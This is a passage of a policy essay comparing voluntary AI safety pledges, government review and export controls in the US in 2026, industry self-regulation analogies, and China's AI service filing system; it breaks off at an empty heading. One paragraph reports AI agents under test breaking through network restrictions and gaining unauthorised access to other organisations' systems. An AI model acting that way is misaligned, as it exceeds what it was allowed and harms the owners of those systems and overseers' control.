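A company can score low and still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies earned full marks for watermarking, several of them because they made no audio or images to watermark. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. All 16 earned the point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a government agency.

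Fewer companies met the more demanding indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every kind of risk in the pledge. Even these results do not show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior, because nobody scored the companies before they signed.

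All of the five large American laboratories except xAI signed the pledge in July 2023. If each laboratory's share of risky activity equals its share of the five's computing power at the end of 2025, and its score is used for p, a rough estimate of the pledge's reach is 0.70. The unweighted average score for all 16 companies is much lower because it gives Adobe the same weight as OpenAI. The weighted estimate omits what companies did in private and includes what they would have done anyway, and the second error is probably larger.

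### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average compliance score of 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both averages match the individual scores in the study's tables. On the face of it, adding more companies weakened compliance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the 24-point gap arose because the promises fitted the first group's business better. The commitments dealt mainly with the risks of powerful new models, but in the later group Salesforce sells office software and Scale AI supplied training data. Some promises, above all securing model weights, made little sense for such companies. The later group had two months less time, but this can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before evidence collection ended.

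We can partly test that explanation by dropping the two indicators that fit worst, which are weight security and watermarking, where many companies scored by default. The first group then averages about 68 per cent and the second about 40. The gap grows slightly, so those two commitments do not explain it. It could still plausibly come from a general lack of interest in frontier safety among companies that build few frontier models.

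Inflection, a chatbot start-up, is the only company that signed early without being large, so it is the only test of which factor explains the scores. It signed in July 2023 and scored 37 per cent, level with Adobe and Stability AI from the later group. The other six early signatories averaged 74 per cent, and they were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But Inflection is a poor test because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. There is no evidence in the scores that the large laboratories tried less hard after smaller companies joined. The average fell as the group grew because the new companies had less to do and less at stake.

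The wording also changed between the rounds. In July the pledge applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, which a smaller developer might never build. In September it applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The change covered the new signatories' work, but two companies could now sign nominally the same pledge and have different obligations. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for each company or each layer of the supply chain, stating what would count as fulfilment, and requiring a public report some months later.

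The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several continents signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below those thresholds. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The number of signatories later rose to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not produced the promised framework. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework has been published, which makes this promise better designed than most of those made at the White House. They would find it much harder to judge whether a company would really hold back a finished model.

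### China's industry commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments at the request of the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories include the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI and the larger firms Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models by methods such as red-teaming, protect their data and infrastructure, allow some outside oversight, and support research on frontier safety.

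Most of the best-known Chinese developers signed voluntary commitments at once, contrary to the prediction that many developers in a dispersed ecosystem never sign. The prediction may still hold for lesser-known developers on the register of AI services.

Unlike the White House, CAICT also asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the data they used for testing, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. A request from a ministry's own institute is hard for a Chinese company to ignore, even without a penalty. But the reports were for CAICT's use, and no outside group has scored the Chinese signatories as Wang and colleagues scored the American ones. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, but has not published the results.

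A second round of commitments took place in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new text called for companies to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five companies that had not signed in December joined. DeepSeek did not take part, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported. Nobody has published the reason, and DeepSeek's earlier signature still stands. Its absence matters more than the five additions if the new signatories do less advanced work. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

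The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) convened the second round. Universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks formed it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network whose main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. With so few resources, it can host a signing but can hardly check whether the signatories keep their commitments.

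One of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published something close to what companies pledged in the Seoul commitments. Its risk management framework, written with Concordia AI and released in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's release. The laboratory and Concordia AI offer it as an example for developers to adopt. A public laboratory has therefore provided a collective good that no Chinese company had enough reason to supply alone, roughly as Olson's theory predicts for an industry with many firms.

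### CAICT's voluntary tests

CAICT also runs voluntary safety tests. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register, CAICT tests their products during June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. The 2026 tests cover products ranging from coding models to smartphones. Certificates are useful in marketing, so companies have their own reason to take part.

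Some of the results have been unfavorable. In July 2025 CAICT published risk ratings of 15 models that write computer code, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT was concerned partly about how often a person without expertise could get a model to produce complete code for an attack. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced far more harmful output when users tried to manipulate it.

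ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymizes most such results. A customer who reads that two of 15 models are high-risk cannot tell which ones to avoid, so the companies responsible lose little. CAICT can still press those companies privately, and firms might not volunteer without anonymity. In the United States, by contrast, outsiders can compare what companies publish, but in 2023 no official body had the job of asking for what they left out.

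### Where companies stood in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies in both countries on one scale. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, partly from public documents and partly from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas. The table lists each company's overall grade and the pledges it had signed by 3 June.

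| Company | Pledges signed | White House score, end of 2024 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | 83% | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | White House, Seoul | 77% | C |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | 67% | D+ |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | Seoul, Chinese commitments | none | D- |
| Alibaba | Chinese commitments | none | D- |
| xAI | Seoul | none | F |
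| DeepSeek | Chinese commitments | none | F |
| Mistral (France) | Seoul | none | F |

All nine companies had signed at least one pledge and three of them received failing grades, so a signature alone is weak evidence of a company's conduct. Nationality is not a reliable guide either, since xAI ranks below both Z.ai and Alibaba even though the American companies average higher than the Chinese ones. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, and the reviewers thought these companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

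The index depends on how its reviewers chose to weight the evidence, and a company that publishes a lot gives them more to reward. It also covers only nine large companies, so it provides no information about the smaller developers that matter for weakest-link risk.

Its most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. These are mostly the companies with the best records on testing and disclosure. The weakened pledges match the prediction that firms in a concentrated ecosystem will share test methods but break promises to slow down when keeping them would hurt their business.

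### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

Some industries have policed themselves more successfully. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' position after the accident. The public and the government would judge the whole industry by its worst plant, so each company had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants.

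About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who know the work and are hard to fool. The team spends a couple of weeks watching operators, reading records and interviewing staff, then reports to the company's chief executive. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant endangers.

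The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance, because the mutual insurer they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers them when setting premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO has a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor and can shut one down.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant suggests that INPO's influence depended heavily on the commission. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top management changed soon afterwards. Peer pressure had more effect once the idle plant was costing its owner a great deal of money. American reactors became more reliable in the decade after 1979,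 but the commission also tightened its rules over that period, so the improvement cannot be attributed to INPO alone.

INPO inspected an unconcentrated industry, in which several dozen utilities ran reactors, some of them only one. Having that many firms can undermine the conditions for collective action, but nearly all of those conditions were in place. The licences gave INPO a complete list of operators, the insurer rewarded good grades, and the regulator could punish bad ones. The utilities also sold power in separate territories, mostly as regulated monopolies, and lost nothing when a neighbour copied their safety methods.

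The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster considered this model in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*. The drilling rig's explosion in April 2010 had killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission wanted the oil industry to create its own safety institute but doubted that it could simply copy INPO, because oil companies compete directly and guard their technology. Wells and rigs also differ far more than reactors do, and an operator relies on many contractors. The industry's standards body, the American Petroleum Institute, was also its chief lobbyist, so the commission wanted the new institute kept separate from it. The commission also wanted a stronger public regulator behind the new institute. The industry opened a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

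The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had neither outside inspection nor real penalties in its early years, and its results were the opposite of INPO's. King and Lenox (2000) found that the programme's American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

AI developers share a fate to some extent, as nuclear utilities do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that AI agents under test at OpenAI broke through network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. The White House accord, which calls for outside auditors and regular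 meetings on standards, followed within weeks.

In most other respects the developers look more like oil companies. They sell competing products, keep their methods secret and have no common insurer to reward a good grade. The federal government can stop a release, as it did with an Anthropic model in June 2026, but no standing agency licenses every developer. The accord's auditors could still do useful work. INPO's history suggests that their findings would have more effect if other chief executives saw them, insurance premiums rose after a bad report, and a regulator could act on one.

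### Promises to slow down

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how leading AI laboratories began to make promises about speed in September 2026. Dario Amodei wrote that the industry should slow the improvement of its most capable models, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same access. Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction. The promise that a rival copied was the one about inspection, which does not cause any laboratory to lose customers.

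Anthropic then went further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to the September call for a slowdown. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese models.

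The delay may be a real sacrifice for Anthropic but still have little effect on the race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work both continue during the delay.

OpenAI proposed a different plan on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would agree on the limits together and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A shared limit would keep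 a careful company from falling behind alone, but it would restrain no one until every serious competitor agreed to it.

Both plans leave their makers free to change course. Executives who decided on a six-week delay can end it after four, and it is reasonable to worry that they might, since earlier pause pledges have been abandoned. Amodei does not treat promises as enough either. The November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Such a law would bind both Anthropic and its American competitors.

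A voluntary commitment among American developers would not bind Chinese ones, and critics disagree about how much this matters. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland responds that making them very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree mostly about how long alignment research will take, which nobody can yet estimate with much confidence.

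Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies should start alone, even though each can slow only its own pace. They examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to the second signature on a document, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They ask laboratories to begin by publishing who can stop a training run or a release, and how long checking takes compared with building. Publishing this puts a company at little disadvantage in the race. A contract that gives an outsider the power to stop the work would come later, followed by a law.

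A promise to slow down is harder to start, because a single fast developer can defeat its purpose. If the six American and twelve Chinese organisations with the largest models each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a joint promise, independently of the others, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that all six American organisations kept it and about a 40 per cent chance that all eighteen did. The true chances are probably lower, because the leading companies have already made their promises to pause conditional on what their rivals do, so one defection would release the rest.

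## Licensing and government review before release

A company that needs a licence to release a model must wait until an official approves it. Waiting costs money, so the company has a strong reason to hand over whatever the official asks for, and if the evidence is unclear the model stays unreleased. Under a pledge, the company can still release the model whenever it likes, and anyone who objects has to act afterwards.

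For licensing to work, officials must know who has to apply, have a test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, and have the authority to refuse a model that fails. In the sum for reach, p is then roughly the chance that the test detects a danger times the chance that officials act on the result. If the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and officials refuse 90 per cent of those, licensing stops 72 per cent of dangerous releases by the developers it covers.

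The United States has never passed a law requiring a licence to release an AI model. But in June 2026, federal officials forced one leading company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold back its own.

### Mythos and the June order

The episode began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Such a model can help defenders find and fix software weaknesses, or help attackers exploit them. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led the early calls with technology companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber threats, played a secondary role after deep staff cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share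 threat intelligence with.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body.

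Within the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. A further clause bars reading this part of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Industry had already weakened the plan. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a critical legal essay, notes that officials first intended the window to last 90 days and that, by press accounts, cutting it to 30 was essential to calming sceptical companies. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, an influential adviser who by then worked outside the White House, secured both the shorter window and a voluntary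 plan while others pushed for a mandatory one.

Just Security points out that the 30 days run before release to trusted partners, not the public. They therefore do not limit the whole delay. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long such partners can have exclusive access to a model. A developer could co-operate fully and still not know when it could sell its model to everyone else.

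The benchmark also measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

### Eighteen days of export controls

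On 12 June, seven weeks before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department require a named company to get an export licence for a particular product without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. In the letter, the department cited the risk of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.

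Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An online service usually knows a customer's payment details and rough location but not their nationality, so a restriction on foreigners in effect cut off everyone. The Commerce Department then authorised release to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

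The order invokes no statute, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory permit system without one. But Commerce could draw on export-control law for the directive. Congress wrote the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to control goods, software and technology that leave the country. The act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and from the ordinary route of judicial review, which makes the power quick to use and hard to challenge.

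It was less clear that this power covered models that customers use over the internet. For years, Commerce had advised cloud companies that letting someone run software on a remote server did not count as exporting it. Mayer Brown calls the new reading unprecedented. Anthropic might have contested that reading in court, but its best models would have been offline while it waited for a ruling. The company did not object to the power in principle. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it supported a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

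### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while the directive against Anthropic was still in force, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

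Anthropic and OpenAI had about 48 per cent of the combined computing power of the five largest American laboratories at the end of 2025. If computing power is a fair measure of risky activity, one letter and one request had restricted the newest models of the developers responsible for nearly half of that activity among the five.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, and an official confirmed this two days later without giving details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while large technology companies pitched ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts.

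Officials showed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right that asked the White House to publish the framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and received 132 pages, almost all blacked out. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions the public record does not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

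The administration's public position has meanwhile moved back towards self-policing. At the White House event on 29 September where six companies signed their accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord leaves Executive Order 14409 in place, and Commerce could send another letter at any time.

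The independence of the federal testers is also in doubt. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on 8 November. If the same office directs the testers and decides on releases, it is harder to tell whether a test result reflects the model or political pressure.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

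The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that government review now works as licensing in practice. It concedes that no single step created a licence, but says the government had set the standards, influenced who received models early, and decided when two companies could serve the public. It also argues that the directive against Anthropic implicitly threatened everyone else, which made the framework voluntary "in name only".

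The administration can point to the order's own disclaimer and to OpenAI's consent. The argument that OpenAI consented because it feared export controls is an inference. OpenAI acknowledged a request but never mentioned such a fear, though it would have been reasonable while its main rival's models were offline. Better evidence would come from a developer that declined such a request and released its model anyway.

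In June, the government's power was closer to a veto than to a licensing system. It could stop a model, but developers did not have to apply, and the benchmark for identifying which models needed attention was not yet due. The August framework may have brought the arrangement closer to licensing by adding a regular procedure. As long as the framework is voluntary and secret, though, companies can stay out without breaking any rule, and those that want to comply may not know how.

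The episode partly contradicts the earlier prediction that leading firms in a concentrated ecosystem would shape the tests, since an official block on a leading firm's model was to count as evidence against it. Anthropic could not prevent the emergency directive, but the companies had a good deal of influence over the permanent procedure. The industry got the review window cut by two-thirds, and the order names AI developers as the government's partners in designing the framework.

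### The cost of secrecy and discretion

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark's hacking tasks secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks. It could still publish who should apply, how long a review takes, what happens to a model that fails, and how a company can appeal.

Small developers lose most from this uncertainty. Just Security cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order has no criteria for trusted partners and urged companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances. A company with a Washington office can easily do that, but a university laboratory or a ten-person start-up may not know whom to contact. Just Security also argues that large firms may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a comprehensive federal law, a form of regulatory capture that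 does not require a formal regulator.

Discretion also makes it hard to judge the government's motives. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or who holds back a company's product while a competitor his family has invested in goes ahead. Nobody has shown that either happened. The Defense Department, however, had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, and was in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The think tank accepts that the June directive may have been legitimate. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell a justified recall from a continuation of that dispute.

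Its proposed remedy is a law that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These safeguards would slow refusals, which matters if a dangerous model is already on sale. The law could allow an immediate suspension and require the government to justify it within days.

### How much depended on having few firms

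The review work itself would be manageable even in a large industry. One team that spent 30 days on each model could review twelve a year. The 68 American models in Akimitsu's broad sample for 2025 would have occupied about six such teams, and the 79 Chinese ones six or seven. Either government could pay for that many teams, though it might struggle to recruit them. The Tech Force, a US federal scheme launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had hired only ten people by late May 2026, according to Defense One (2026).

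The number of firms mattered more for the informal parts of the process. Officials could brief the main developers at one meeting and write to a single company about a named product. With fifty developers, they would have had to know all of them, follow what each was building, and negotiate each launch separately. Some developers would also have had less reason to comply with requests. OpenAI expects to release many more models and needs the government's goodwill for each, whereas a small developer with one model and no federal customers has less to lose by refusing.

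Officials could act on Mythos in the spring partly because Anthropic had publicly disclosed what the model could do. A secretive developer might have released a similar model before anyone in government had examined it. The order does little to prevent this because it relies on developers to come forward.

Jurisdiction mattered at least as much as numbers. The Commerce Department could threaten Anthropic, an American company, with penalties under American law, but it had no comparable power over Alibaba or DeepSeek. If a foreign developer is six months behind, withholding an American model gives defenders at most about six months to repair their software, though that time may still be well worth having.

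The other federal powers over AI companies depend less on concentration. Export law applies to American companies of any size, though an official still has to know which one to write to. The threat of losing government contracts works only on companies that have them or want them. On balance, the small number of firms better explains why the government acted so quickly and quietly than why it had the power to act. A published law that required developers to apply would depend less on personal contacts, because developers would have to identify themselves.

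### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

For decades, American law has required companies to get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both to build a nuclear reactor and to run it. In 2024 the country had 94 operating reactors at 54 sites, and the commission had about 2,800 staff, or about 52 per site. At the same ratio, five AI laboratories would require about 260 staff, and fifty would require about 2,600.

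At least two of the commission's staff work full-time at each operating plant as resident inspectors. They can go almost anywhere on the site, watch the control room, check repairs and read the plant's own fault reports. The commission limits how long they stay at one plant so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. Resident inspectors are there day to day, including when equipment such as a pump fails, while INPO's teams visit a plant every couple of years.

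Even so, having an inspector on site does not guarantee that the regulator will act. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, so that its owner could look for cracks. The commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general found that a major reason for the delay was the wish to spare the owner financial harm.

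The method also suits reactors better than it suits AI. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas a laboratory may train one model across several data centres and alter it every week. A resident inspector would therefore have to follow the staff and the computing records. The permanent access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to outside evaluators resembles resident inspection, except that the companies can withdraw the access.

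Critics of nuclear licensing say it keeps new companies out. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million on its application for design approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received full certification in January 2023. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no construction of new power reactors between 1978 and 2012.

Licensing only partly explains that gap. Utilities cancelled many orders because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that safety rules explained only some of the rise in the cost of reactors' containment buildings, and that falling productivity on building sites also contributed. But licensing clearly adds to the cost of entry. In May 2025, Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new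 reactors within 18 months.

Even that would be far too long for an AI developer, because the best models tend to keep their lead for only a few months. As with drug approval, the cost and delay would be hardest on small companies, unless the government waived their fees and set firm deadlines for reviewing their applications.

### The Bell telephone monopoly

American telephone regulators dealt mainly with one easily identified company, AT&T, whose Bell System still served about four-fifths of the country's telephones in the early 1980s. The Communications Act of 1934 required AT&T to serve anyone who made a reasonable request and to charge just and reasonable prices. AT&T also needed a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it could build a new interstate line or abandon a service. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 37 per cent in 1940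 to about 90 per cent in 1970, though rising incomes probably explain much of the increase.

To control prices, regulators had to know what the service cost. They let the company collect enough to cover its expenses and earn a fair return on its investment:

allowed revenue = expenses + (rate of return × value of investment)

With expenses of $4 billion, investment of $20 billion and a return of 8 per cent, the company could collect $5.6 billion a year. If it overstated the investment by a tenth, it could collect another $160 million. AT&T supplied the figures for both expenses and investment. It also bought most of its equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric, so an inflated price for a telephone exchange could increase its allowed revenue. In December 1971 the FCC dropped an inquiry into these costs because it lacked the staff, and resumed it only after protests.

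The FCC relied on AT&T's engineering judgement as well. A small company sold the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private. AT&T banned it, arguing that such attachments would harm telephone service. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, and a federal court overturned the decision the following year.

Executive Order 14409 gives officials a better source of information than the FCC had. The NSA can run its own benchmark on a model, so it does not have to accept the developer's account of what the model can do, though it still depends on the developer to tell it that the model exists.

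## Registering thousands of AI services in China

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on models already filed, according to the regulator's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Officials rely on a standing procedure in which developers identify themselves and provincial offices do the first round of checking. They cannot handle that many products by telephoning a few chief executives, as American officials did in June.

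China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to file any service that has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. In practice, this includes almost any chatbot open to the public.

The company first tests itself. It then sends the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office an application form, a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff follow when they label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. It also gives officials access to the chatbot so they can ask it their own questions. The provincial office may send the file back for corrections. Once satisfied, it forwards the case to the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing, which reviews it again and issues a filing number.

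The company must finish the model before it applies. Qian estimates that the process usually takes two to five months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that Beijing's city government has cut its average to two months by giving applicants individual guidance. Once the company has a filing number, it can open the chatbot to the public, and it must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page.

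A company that launches without filing risks a warning, public criticism and an order to fix the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. The final Interim Measures dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) that was in the 2023 draft, though fines under other laws still apply. Suspension is a heavier penalty than that fine for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. The Chinese word for the procedure, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record, but the filing works much like a licence because officials can withhold the filing number and the company cannot lawfully launch without it.

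### Algorithms, models and applications

China's registration rules covered recommendation algorithms before they covered chatbots. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide to Chinese AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), the duty to register began with a March 2022 regulation on these algorithms, which choose the videos, search results or prices that a user sees. A second regulation, in force from January 2023, extended the duty to "deep synthesis", or software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. The second regulation applies both to companies that supply the technology and to those that offer the service.

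An algorithm filing is mostly a disclosure. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment in a national online system. A public chatbot can also need a generative AI filing, which comes before launch and involves outside testing.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
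| What the provider enters | One algorithm, such as a video recommender or voice generator | A service built on a model that the provider trained or fine-tuned | An application that uses a filed model unchanged |
| Who decides | Cyberspace Administration, through a national system | Provincial office, then the Cyberspace Administration | Local office |
| When | Within ten working days of launch | Before launch | Before launch |
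| Entries | Thousands | 1,245 by 31 October 2026 | 955 by 31 October 2026 |

Local registration spares officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. If a travel agency builds an assistant on a chatbot model that Alibaba has already filed, the local office can concentrate on what the agency has added.

Registered applications are now the faster-growing part of the system. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Over the next ten months, filed services grew by two-thirds and registered applications more than doubled. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) reported that Shanghai alone had 211 registered applications by early August.

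A central office can still handle the number of filings. The office completed 133 in September and October 2026, a rate of about 800 a year. If each filing took one tester two weeks, about 35 testers could do the work. The long queues that seemed likely in a dispersed ecosystem have therefore not appeared, although a wait of two to five months could be considered long. Whether the checks are too shallow depends on the danger being considered.

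### What the tests look for

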